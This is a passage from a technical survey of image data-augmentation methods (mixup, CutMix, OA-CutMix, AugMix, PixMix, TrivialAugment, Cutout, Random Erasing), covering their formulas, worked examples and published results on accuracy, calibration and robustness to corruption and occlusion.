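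$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar{\theta}(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar{\theta}(y_i - \bar{y})$$

with random perturbations added that average to zero. Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average training image and the average label. Every example thus shrinks towards the average. For $\alpha = 1$, $\bar{\theta}$ is 0.75, and with ten equally common classes the target for the correct class becomes 0.775 and each of the others gets 0.025. So mixup contains a form of label smoothing.

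A mixup network is therefore trained on shrunken images but tested on full-contrast ones. Carratino and colleagues proposed shrinking test images in the same way, a one-line change to the code, and found that this improved accuracy and calibration.

The second step concerns the perturbations. Consider a model with a single input whose output is a straight line of slope $s$, trained with half the squared error as its loss. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation of the input and $\varepsilon$ that of the label. The average loss on one example is then

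$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tilde{y} - f(\tilde{x})\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Var}(\varepsilon) - 2s\,\text{Cov}(\delta, \varepsilon) + s^2\,\text{Var}(\delta)\big)$$

The term with $s^2$ is the ridge penalty that noise on the input alone would produce, and it pulls the slope towards zero. Mixup changes the label along with the input, which adds the covariance term. Together the two terms pull the slope towards $\text{Cov}(\delta, \varepsilon)/\text{Var}(\delta)$, the rate at which labels change from one training example to another. The network's output may still change between a cat and a dog, but the penalty discourages it from changing faster than the labels do.

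For real networks, Carratino and colleagues derived corresponding penalties from a second-order Taylor approximation. They assumed that the loss and the network are twice differentiable, but networks with ReLU units are not twice differentiable everywhere. The approximation is most accurate for small perturbations, and with $\alpha = 1$ many mixed images are far from both originals. The penalty is strongest in the directions in which training images differ from one another, so the theory gives little reason to expect mixup to help with corruptions that move an image in other directions.

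Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, used a similar approximation to connect mixup with adversarial robustness. They showed that the approximate mixup loss is an upper bound on the approximate loss under small adversarial changes, so lowering the mixup loss also limits the adversarial loss. The proof covers two-class problems where a logistic regression model or simple ReLU network already classifies the training examples correctly. Because it considers only small changes, it does not guarantee robustness to strong attacks. They also proved that the penalty reduces overfitting in some simple models.

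### What changes with a patch

*A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (Park, Yun and Chun, 2022) extended this kind of analysis to every method that combines two images with a mask. In its approximation, mixup and CutMix both penalise how the output depends on the pixels, but they weight pairs of pixels differently. Mixup changes all pixels by the same proportion, so the distance between two pixels makes no difference. CutMix usually replaces neighbouring pixels together and distant ones separately, so its penalty depends on distance. This analysis also relies on a second-order approximation of a smooth loss, a strong assumption for CutMix because it swaps pixels outright instead of shifting them slightly.

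Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, analysed theoretically which features two-layer networks learn from artificial data. Each input consists of patches, some with a feature that indicates the class and others with noise. Some features are much rarer than others. With ordinary training, the networks learned only the common features. Once a network has memorised the noise in an example with a rare feature, it classifies that example correctly, and further training does little to teach it the feature. With Cutout the networks learned rarer features, and with CutMix even rarer ones, because CutMix's area-based label requires every patch to contribute about equally.

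The proof assumes that features fit neatly into patches and that the network is far simpler than any practical classifier. But it suggests why CutMix might help with partly hidden objects, since a network that has learned several features of a class can still recognise the class when one of them is hidden.

### When the label does not fit the picture

Mixing can produce images with wrong labels. Suppose a classifier sorts paint samples into black, grey and white. An equal blend of a black and a white sample is grey, but mixup labels it half black and half white. The network then gets contradictory labels for this blend and for nearly identical real samples labelled "grey". Researchers call this manifold intrusion. The risk is higher when the classes are points on a scale, such as stages of a disease, and when $\alpha$ is large enough to make near-equal blends common. It is probably lower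 for photographs of unrelated objects, because a blend of two rarely looks like a third.

CutMix has a more frequent problem. The patch may contain only grass or sky from image B, yet class B still gets its share of the label. Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, measured how often this happens on ImageNet by using SAM3, a model that outlines named objects in pictures:

- In 13.3% of the mixes, the patch showed no part of B's object, and class B still got 15.3% of the label on average.
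- In 3.7%, the patch hid A's object completely, and class A still got 45.4% on average.
- For the smallest fifth of objects, one or the other happened in a third of the mixes.

Across all mixes, the area-based weight differed by 21.5 percentage points on average from the share of visible object pixels.

OA-CutMix (object-aware CutMix) leaves the mixed image as it is and changes only the label. SAM3 outlines the object in every training image once, before training starts. For each mix, the code then scores how much of each object is visible, $f_A$ and $f_B$, and sets

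$$\lambda_{\text{oa}} = \frac{f_A}{f_A + f_B}$$

The absolute version counts each object's visible pixels. The relative version uses the visible fraction of each object, so a small object counts as much as a large one. Suppose 8,000 of a dog's 10,000 pixels are still visible, and the patch shows 1,000 of a cat's original 4,000 pixels. If the patch covers a quarter of the image, CutMix gives the dog 0.75 of the label. The absolute version gives it 8,000/9,000, or 0.89, and the relative version gives it 0.8/(0.8 + 0.25), or 0.76. If the patch shows only background, both versions give the dog the whole label.

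Nauen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a 200-class part of ImageNet. They used two sizes of residual network and two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and learns how much each square should draw on information from the others. The averages over six settings for each type of network were:

| Training | DeiT accuracy | DeiT ECE | ResNet accuracy | ResNet ECE |
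|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 61.71% | 14.78% | 72.14% | 9.33% |
| mixup | 67.74% | 6.03% | 74.05% | 12.18% |
| FMix | 69.87% | 6.91% | 74.87% | 7.65% |
| CutMix | 74.02% | 8.75% | 75.27% | 9.08% |
| OA-CutMix, relative | 75.92% | 3.96% | 76.28% | 4.76% |

The relative version was more accurate than CutMix in all 12 settings, though sometimes by less than 0.1 points, and had a lower ECE in ten of them. The absolute version's average ECE was lower still, at 3.27% for DeiT and 4.27% for the residual networks. Mixup lowered ECE for one type of network and raised it for the other, which fits the wider disagreement over whether it improves calibration.

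The better labels may not explain the whole improvement. To check, Nauen and colleagues shuffled the outlines, so that each image got the outline of an object from another class. On TinyImageNet, the larger DeiT reached 58.86% with CutMix, 62.50% with the shuffled outlines and 64.94% with the correct ones. More than half of the gain therefore remained with the wrong outlines. Perhaps objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so that even a wrong outline roughly shows where the object is, or perhaps labels closer to 0 and 1 are useful in themselves.

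Wrong labels may matter most in fine-grained tasks, where the classes differ only in small details. When Nauen and colleagues adapted a pretrained 50-layer residual network to recognise aircraft models, CutMix lowered accuracy from 86.02% to 72.07%, while the absolute version of OA-CutMix raised it to 87.28%. On car models, CutMix lowered it from 90.16% to 76.58%. Such large losses need confirmation, because the ordinary network in their bird experiment reached only 9.44%, which looks like a failed run. *MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller effects for a DeiT adapted to the same kinds of tasks. CutMix lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on aircraft and 0.4 on birds but raised it by 1.6 on cars, while mixup raised it on all three.

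Producing the outlines for TinyImageNet's 100,000 images took 152 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 223 minutes for a complete CutMix training run, though later runs can reuse the outlines. The method also depends on SAM3 recognising the objects, which may be a problem for medical or other specialised images.

### Recognising partly covered objects

Training on pasted patches should help when something hides part of an object, and Jin and colleagues tested this on a wide range of coverage. They trained DeiT-Small on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data, with random crops, flips and other standard alterations in every case, and then covered between 0% and 90% of each test image. The accuracies were:

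| Share covered | No mixing | mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.46% | 78.74% | 80.16% |
| 10% | 74.03% | 78.17% | 79.23% |
| 20% | 72.85% | 77.11% | 78.20% |
| 30% | 71.36% | 76.21% | 76.87% |
| 40% | 69.91% | 74.31% | 75.21% |
| 50% | 67.94% | 71.85% | 72.92% |
| 60% | 64.71% | 68.13% | 69.24% |
| 70% | 60.42% | 62.40% | 64.63% |
| 80% | 51.65% | 51.45% | 55.95% |
| 90% | 34.08% | 33.08% | 39.69% |

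CutMix was the most accurate of the three at every level of coverage. Its lead over training without mixing was 4.7 points on uncovered images and stayed between about 4 and 6 points as coverage increased. Covering half of the image lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for the network trained without mixing and by 7.2 points for the CutMix network. In this experiment, CutMix mostly improved accuracy in general, and covering the image harmed the network almost as much as it did without mixing. Mixup kept its lead over training without mixing up to moderate coverage and lost it at 80%.

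CutMix's advantage was larger on CIFAR-100. When half of the image was covered, a smaller DeiT's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.4% without mixing and from 79.6% to 70.3% with CutMix. With 80% covered, accuracy was 13.3% without mixing and 35.8% with CutMix. Mixup was not much better than no mixing, with 53.6% accuracy at half coverage and 16.0% at 80%. So CutMix can give extra protection against occlusion, but the ImageNet result shows that the amount varies a lot with the data and the network.

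MergeMix, Jin and colleagues' own method, uses the network's attention to choose which regions to mix. It did better than CutMix under heavy occlusion on ImageNet, with 52.0% accuracy when 90% of the image was covered. But one CIFAR-100 network trained with MergeMix reached 51.7% with half of the image covered and 64.8% with 80% covered. Accuracy should not normally rise as more of the image is covered, so a test at a single level of coverage could easily rank the methods wrongly.

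### CutMix when every pixel has a label

In semantic segmentation, CutMix might improve the predictions or only their confidence. Landgraf and Ulrich trained six models on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. Three were versions of DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, and three of SegFormer, a transformer. They trained each model for 250 passes through the data, with and without CutMix, applied with a probability of 50%. Then, without further training, they tested the models on clear images and on the same scenes with three densities of artificial fog.

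They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over all classes. They also marked the more uncertain half of the pixels in each image and counted how many of the wrong predictions fell in that half. Random marking would catch half of them. Each pair in the table gives the figure without CutMix first, then the figure with it.

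| Model | mIoU, clear | mIoU, densest fog | Errors marked as uncertain, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-34 | 0.743 → 0.743 | 0.568 → 0.567 | 73.1% → 83.8% |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 0.774 → 0.754 | 0.585 → 0.565 | 79.7% → 84.8% |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-152 | 0.762 → 0.774 | 0.573 → 0.605 | 77.7% → 81.7% |
| SegFormer, B0 | 0.658 → 0.688 | 0.470 → 0.467 | 71.3% → 80.7% |
| SegFormer, B3 | 0.759 → 0.771 | 0.641 → 0.642 | 70.7% → 75.8% |
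| SegFormer, B5 | 0.788 → 0.773 | 0.675 → 0.667 | 76.6% → 72.1% |

CutMix made no consistent difference to accuracy. The gains and losses in the densest fog almost cancel out, so there is no sign that it helped the models segment foggy scenes. But it made uncertainty a better guide to errors in five of the six models, by 4 to 11 percentage points. On clear images, the ECE improved in two models, stayed the same in two and worsened in two. Landgraf and Ulrich report that calibration and uncertainty were better with CutMix in most of the foggy tests.

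They attribute the largest SegFormer's poor result to an unlucky choice of checkpoint (the saved state of the network that they tested), because the model's averages over all of training were better with CutMix. That may be right, but if the choice of checkpoint can reverse one model's result, the other five comparisons also need repeated training runs before anyone relies on the size of the gains.

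## Mixing an image with altered copies or patterns: AugMix and PixMix

AugMix blends an image with altered copies of itself, and PixMix blends it with abstract pictures such as fractals. Unlike Mixup and CutMix, neither adds an image from a second class, so the label doesn't have to be split and a picture of a dog keeps the full label "dog". The label can still be wrong if an alteration is too strong. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bird whose changed colours make it seem to belong to another species.

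### How AugMix makes a training image

AugMix builds each new image in three steps:

1. Make three altered copies. For each copy, choose one, two or three transformations at random and apply them one after another to the original. Each such sequence is a chain.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and average the copies with those weights.
3. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original.

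If $c_i(x)$ is the result of chain $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the new image is

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

The transformations include rotating, shifting and shearing the image, posterising it (using fewer brightness levels) and solarising it (inverting the bright pixels). Here is the calculation for one pixel with a brightness of 200 in the original, using invented values:

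| Chain | Transformations | Brightness after the chain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rotate | 120 | 0.5 |
| 2 | shift, posterise | 160 | 0.3 |
| 3 | shear, equalise, solarise | 60 | 0.2 |

The weighted average is 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 160 + 0.2 × 60 = 120. If $m$ is 0.6, the pixel becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 120 = 168.

Averaging several short chains of transformations and adding back some of the original image produces varied images while limiting the distortion. A single long chain could also produce variety, but its many transformations may make the object unrecognisable.

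### The consistency loss

The full method makes two blends of each image and runs the network on both of them and on the original. If the three predictions are $p_1$ (for the original), $p_2$ and $p_3$, and $M$ is their average, the loss is

$$\ell(p_1, y) + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, M) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three predictions agree and grows as they differ more. Only the prediction for the original is compared with the label, so the blends affect training only through this second term.

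Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 on the original, 0.7 on one blend and 0.3 on the other, with the rest going to "cat". The divergence is 0.099. If the 0.3 rises to 0.75, the divergence falls to 0.004. The divergence cannot exceed $\log 3$, about 1.1, so one very different prediction has a limited effect.

### What the blending and the loss each contribute

Hendrycks and colleagues separated the parts of AugMix by training a 40-layer wide residual network on the CIFAR datasets. The figures are average errors on the corrupted test images:

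| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random transformations, no blending | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random transformations and consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blending, no consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blending and consistency loss (full AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random transformations alone lower the error on CIFAR-10-C by about 10 points, out of a total reduction of 16. Blending lowers it by another 3.5 to 4 points, and adding the consistency loss lowers it by about 2 more. On CIFAR-100-C, blending lowers the error by 4 to 5 points and the consistency loss lowers it by 3 to 4. Combining AugMix with mixup, however, raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

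The consistency loss also adds the most computation, because the network has to process three versions of every image. Some of its benefit may come from that extra computation, which the ablation does not control for. MosaicML's *AugMix*, a page of software documentation, describes a version that omits the loss to save computation. This version raised clean ImageNet accuracy by about 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 in the original experiment. Even without the loss, preparing the images made training take between 1.1 and 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the model.

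Other losses that encourage similar predictions may work too. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, compared several such losses on CIFAR-10 and favoured the squared distance between the scores before softmax. They measured accuracy under the worst of a few changes to each image. When the changes affected contrast, adding this loss to ordinary augmentation raised that accuracy from 77.7% to 83.4%. When the changes removed fine texture, it rose from 76.5% to 79.4%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.3% to 82.0%.

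In the original AugMix experiment on ImageNet, AugMix lowered a 50-layer residual network's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, it lowered the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, averaged over four networks, from 23.0% to 8.5%. The RMS calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE.

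### How PixMix makes a training image

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, looked for material with more structure than noise or simple transformations provide. They collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are artificial pictures that strongly activate particular units of a neural network. The procedure is:

1. Start with the original image or, half of the time, a version with one random transformation.
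2. Choose a number of rounds from 0 to 4.
3. In each round, take either a newly altered copy of the original or a picture from the collection, and combine it with the current image by adding or multiplying, with random weights.
4. Keep the original label.

On average there are two rounds, and about one image in ten goes through unchanged. Multiplying leaves the fractal's dark lines much more visible than adding does. For example, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), adding an image pixel of 0.64 and a fractal pixel of 0.01 with weights of one half gives 0.325, while multiplying them with exponents of one half gives 0.08. In practice, the weights need not add up to 1.

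### What PixMix improved

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network. They measured consistency by the flip rate, which is how often the predicted class changes as an image is gradually moved, brightened or otherwise altered. For anomaly detection they used the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives an unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

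| Measure | Flips and crops | mixup | AugMix, no consistency loss | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 21.3% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Error on corrupted images | 50.0% | 48.0% | 35.4% | 30.5% |
| Flip rate | 10.7% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Error under PGD attack | 96.8% | 97.4% | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| RMS calibration error, corrupted images | 31.2% | 13.0% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| Anomaly detection (AUROC, higher is better) | 77.7% | 71.7% | 84.9% | 89.3% |

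PixMix came first on every line, but the comparison with AugMix is not quite fair. Hendrycks and colleagues left out AugMix's consistency loss because it needs at least three times the memory. In the earlier ablation, that loss improved the result on CIFAR-100-C by 3.9 points, and PixMix's lead here is 4.9 points. The two experiments used different networks, so the figures can't simply be subtracted, but the full version of AugMix might have come close to PixMix on corrupted images.

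The adversarial result has little practical value. Although the attack could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, a quarter of the limit that Chun and colleagues used, the PixMix network misclassified 93% of the images. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced every tested method to zero accuracy.

The anomaly detection average also combines very different results. In a separate test, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted a network trained on photographs of places. PixMix raised its average AUROC from 64.2% to 87.6%, and the network perfectly separated ordinary images from two kinds of random noise and a set of artificial blobs. But for photographs of places from unknown classes, the AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 62.3%. The improvement will probably be much smaller than the average suggests for users whose unfamiliar inputs are likely to be realistic photographs.

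PixMix achieves most of its gain in corruption robustness without the fractals. When it combined each CIFAR-100 image only with altered copies of itself, the error on corrupted images was 34.1%, 16 points below the baseline. Adding the abstract pictures reduced this error to 30.5%. They improved calibration more, reducing calibration error from 15.5% to 8.1%. Ordinary photographs from the web were less useful than the abstract pictures, giving 34.5% error on corrupted images and 12.9% calibration error.

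On ImageNet, PixMix lowered the mCE of a pretrained 50-layer residual network from 78.2% to 65.8% after 90 further passes through the data. Averaging the published corruption errors by group shows where the improvement came from:

| Corruptions | Flips and crops | AugMix, no consistency loss | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 79.3% | 69.7% | 52.0% |
| Blur | 82.5% | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| Weather | 72.3% | 65.8% | 60.0% |
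| Digital | 79.3% | 72.3% | 69.3% |

PixMix helped enormously with noise and very little with blur, where AugMix did better despite its higher mCE.

### TrivialAugment, the simple alternative

*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) is a much simpler method. For each training image, it randomly picks one transformation from a fixed list and a strength, then applies the transformation once. It uses no blending or extra loss and has nothing to tune.

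The TrivialAugment paper examined whether elaborate methods for choosing augmentations were worth the computation. AutoAugment searches for sequences of transformations that give good validation accuracy, and its search on CIFAR-10 took more than half a year of processor time. On ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network reached 77.2% accuracy with standard augmentation, 77.6% with AutoAugment and 78.1% with TrivialAugment. On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment raised a wide residual network's accuracy from 82.2% to 84.3%, compared with 82.9% for AutoAugment.

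Müller and Hutter measured these accuracies on clean images and did not test corruption robustness, so TrivialAugment's lead over AugMix on ImageNet does not show which is better under noise or blur. Yang and colleagues found that TrivialAugment did better than mixup on ImageNet-C but worse on the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar. TrivialAugment is still widely used. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), PyTorch's best image classifiers use it together with mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing.

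### Resemblance between training and test

Hendrycks and colleagues kept AugMix's training separate from the test by removing noise, blur, brightness, contrast and several other operations from its list. Mintun and colleagues showed that this precaution may not be enough. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with various transformations other than motion blur, then tested them on motion-blurred images. Geometric transformations such as shifts helped a lot, but colour changes did not help, probably because overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

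To measure such resemblance, they recorded how each transformation changes the activations in the last hidden layer of a trained network, averaged over 100 images. Call this average change $f(t)$ for a transformation $t$. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a}\; \bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \bigr\rVert$$

where $a$ runs over 100,000 random samples from the augmentation method and the expectation averages over samples of the corruption. The distance is small if even one sampled alteration comes close to the corruption. Mintun and colleagues calculated it for all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer mistakes on corruptions that resembled their training images. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

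The original AugMix results fit this explanation. Corruption error fell most for contrast and motion blur, by 21 and 18 points. Blending shifted copies imitates motion blur, and AugMix's list of operations still includes autocontrast, which stretches the range of brightness in an image.

ImageNet-C-bar shows how much of a gain carries over to less similar corruptions. These are plain average errors:

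| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| Noise added to a patch (Patch Gaussian) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian did equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. Standard training did about equally well on both tests, as did several robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, so the new test is not simply harder. But the result depends on which corruptions are included. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AugMix's error would be 54.3%, against 57.4% for standard augmentation.

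In the PixMix paper's experiments, the method reduced the error on ImageNet-C-bar from 61.0% to 44.3%. About 60% of that reduction came from three of the ten corruptions, which weakens the evidence for a general improvement. Two of the three overlay the image with regular waves, and the third uses a cloudy texture called plasma. The fractals and feature visualisations that PixMix mixes in also contain many repeating patterns, so their resemblance to these corruptions may explain part of this gain too, although Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this.

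Gains that depend on the training alterations resembling the test corruptions can still be useful. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Adding many unrelated transformations also did little harm. A method with a broad range of alterations can therefore cover many kinds of corruption, and is more likely to include an alteration that resembles an unforeseen one. Someone who knows which corruptions to expect can check whether any of the training images resemble them.

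### DeepAugment, AugMix and natural shifts

New photographs and artworks give a more independent test than synthetic corruptions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes training images through a network built to compress or enlarge pictures. As it does so, it randomly disturbs the network's weights and activations, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The output shows the same object with strange colours and textures. The classifier then trains on the clean images and two distorted sets.

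On ImageNet-R's paintings, toys and other renditions, the results for a 50-layer residual network were:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-R | Error on photographs of the same classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% | 7.9% |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 7.1% |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.2% | 8.0% |

The combination lowered the error by almost 11 points while barely changing it on ordinary photographs. It also had the lowest error on a set of 1,000 real blurry photographs. Neither method was designed to imitate paintings or real blur, so these gains are harder to attribute to a close match between the training alterations and the test images.

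The gains did not extend to every natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts and tested them in France. The error there was 56.7% with standard training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment, compared with 27% to 31% on North American images. On clothing photographs with changed viewpoint, size or occlusion, AugMix helped only about as much as it did on ordinary test images. Both methods change the colour, texture and small-scale geometry of training images, but neither can add examples of French shopfronts.

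### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some of the strongest methods still use AugMix. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* names NoisyMix as the top method for corrupted CIFAR images on RobustBench, a public ranking. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with a form of mixup that acts on noisy internal activations.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares AugMix, PixMix, DeepAugment and other methods on CIFAR, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. It offers an explanation based on how close the altered images are to the originals, which does not depend on the test corruptions. Every method that produced some images close to the originals improved overall robustness to corruptions, attacks and changes of domain. AugMix produced many such images and was among the best. Style transfer, which repaints photographs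 in the style of artworks, produced none and did not improve robustness. But in the original AugMix experiments, a version of style transfer lowered the mCE from 80.6% to 73.3% when the network also trained on ordinary photographs, so closeness to the originals is probably not the whole explanation.

Published scores for AugMix also differ. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) reports an mCE of 68.2% for a 50-layer residual network with automatically tuned AugMix, close to the 68.4% from 2019. But it lists 65.3% as the published AugMix result. If a new method claims to beat AugMix by two or three points, the difference may therefore come from which published score was used for comparison.

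Much of the recent evidence comes from older kinds of network. *S²-FracMix* (2026), a newer mixing method that keeps the label whole, reached 53.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C with an 18-layer residual network, compared with 46.7% for CutMix. The comparison includes other image-mixing methods but not AugMix or PixMix. People who start from a large pretrained model have another reason not to rely on the original scores. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* points out that pretraining on large datasets can itself make a model much more robust to such shifts. That may leave less for augmentation to improve.

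## Covering part of the image: Cutout and Random Erasing

Cutout and Random Erasing hide one region of an image and keep its label, so the network has to classify the image from what is still visible. They leave the other pixels unchanged, whereas AugMix and PixMix can change every pixel.

### How Random Erasing chooses a rectangle

In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) gave this procedure, with the settings they used for classification:

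1. With a probability of 0.5, go on to step 2. Otherwise leave the image unchanged.
2. Draw the area $S_e$ of the rectangle, between 2% and 40% of the image.
3. Draw its aspect ratio $r$ (height divided by width), between 0.3 and 3.33.
4. Compute the height $\sqrt{S_e\, r}$ and the width $\sqrt{S_e / r}$.
5. Draw a position for the top left corner anywhere in the image. If the rectangle does not fit, return to step 2.
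6. Give every pixel in the rectangle its own random value between 0 and 255.

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 50,176 pixels, an area of 10% and an aspect ratio of 0.5 give a rectangle of about 5,018 pixels. Its height is $\sqrt{5018 \times 0.5} \approx 50$ pixels and its width is $\sqrt{5018 / 0.5} \approx 100$. It fits only if its top-left corner is at least 100 pixels from the right edge and 50 from the bottom, which is true of about 43% of random corner positions.

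Retrying until a rectangle fits makes small rectangles more common, because large ones fit in fewer places. A square covering 2% of the image fits 74% of the time, compared with 14% for one covering 40%. With the settings above, the rectangles that fit cover about 14% of the image on average, below the 21% midpoint of the permitted range. Half of the images stay whole, so training hides about 7% of all pixels.

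What fills the erased area matters less than the erasing itself. An 18-layer residual network had a 5.17% error on CIFAR-10 without erasing. Erasing reduced the error to 4.31% with random values, 4.35% with the average ImageNet colour, 4.62% with black and 4.85% with white.

### How Cutout differs

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, shifted the pixel values so that their average was zero, then set a square of fixed size to zero in every training image. They placed the square's centre anywhere in the image and let the square extend past the border. Allowing it past the border was critical for good results, probably because the network needs some images that are mostly visible. Keeping the square inside the image but applying it only half of the time worked about as well.

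The first version of Cutout covered the regions that had most strongly activated the network, often a head or a wheel. Randomly placed squares worked just as well, so the final version uses those instead.

The best size depended on the dataset. DeVries and Taylor held out 10% of the training images to choose it, and then measured the test error over five runs. The results here are for wide residual networks:

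| Dataset | Image side | Square side | Error without Cutout | Error with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 16 pixels | 3.87% | 3.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 pixels | 8 pixels | 18.80% | 18.41% |
| Street-view house numbers (SVHN) | 32 pixels | 20 pixels | 1.60% | 1.30% |
| STL-10 (ten classes, few labelled images) | 96 pixels | 32 pixels | 14.21% | 12.74% |

CIFAR-100's classes include several kinds of tree, and telling a maple from an oak depends on small details that a large square can hide. This is probably why the square that worked best on CIFAR-100 had a quarter of the area of the one that worked best on CIFAR-10.

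### Using more than one part of the object

Erasing is meant to reduce a network's reliance on a single part of the object. Suppose a ten-class network recognises cats only by their heads, and erasing hides the head in one cat picture in ten. If the network can only guess on those pictures, its loss on them is about 2.3. If its loss on the other cat pictures is 0.01, the average is about 0.24, almost all of it from the pictures with hidden heads. Training can lower the loss on those pictures only if the network learns to use the legs, tail or fur, or the background.

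Hiding scattered pixels does not have this effect, because neighbouring pixels contain nearly the same information. When Zhong and colleagues set a random 10% of the pixels to zero in half of the training images, CIFAR-10 error rose from 5.17% to 6.38%.

DeVries and Taylor also compared the activations of two 18-layer networks, one trained with Cutout and one without. More units responded strongly in the deeper layers of the Cutout network, which fits the idea that it used more features, though the comparison doesn't show which ones.

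Zhong and colleagues tested occlusion by covering random rectangles of the CIFAR-10 test images. With half of each image covered, the error was 75.04% for the ordinary network and 56.36% for the one trained with Random Erasing. That is a large improvement, though the second network still got most of the images wrong. The test also used the same range of shapes and the same random fill as the training, so it is weak evidence of how the network would handle real obstacles.

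Real obstacles often have gaps. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, collected 88,000 images of naturally occluded objects in 23 classes. Networks, especially convolutional ones, had much more trouble than people recognizing objects seen through fences or leaves. Transformers did better, but *OASIC* (2026) notes that their accuracy also falls under heavy or structured occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues tested mixup and CutMix but neither erasing method, so it remains unclear how much training with solid rectangles helps with fences and leaves. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) describes artificial covers that resemble such obstacles more closely, including evenly spaced bars and randomly chosen grid cells.

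### Why noise and blur are a different problem

Learning to recognize an animal by its tail when its head is hidden helps a network little against noise and blur, which affect every part of an image. Mintun and colleagues found that networks cope best with corruptions that resemble the alterations used in training. This also suggests that erasing helps little against blur, since a blank rectangle looks nothing like it.

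In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tested this on ImageNet with a 50-layer residual network. Cutout raised the mCE from 75.3% to 75.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.2%. As a percentage of AlexNet's error, the network's error rose from 72.2% to 72.7% for shot noise and from 81.0% to 82.1% for motion blur, but fell from 81.5% to 79.8% for defocus blur. These differences are small and go in both directions, so Cutout apparently had little effect on corruption robustness.

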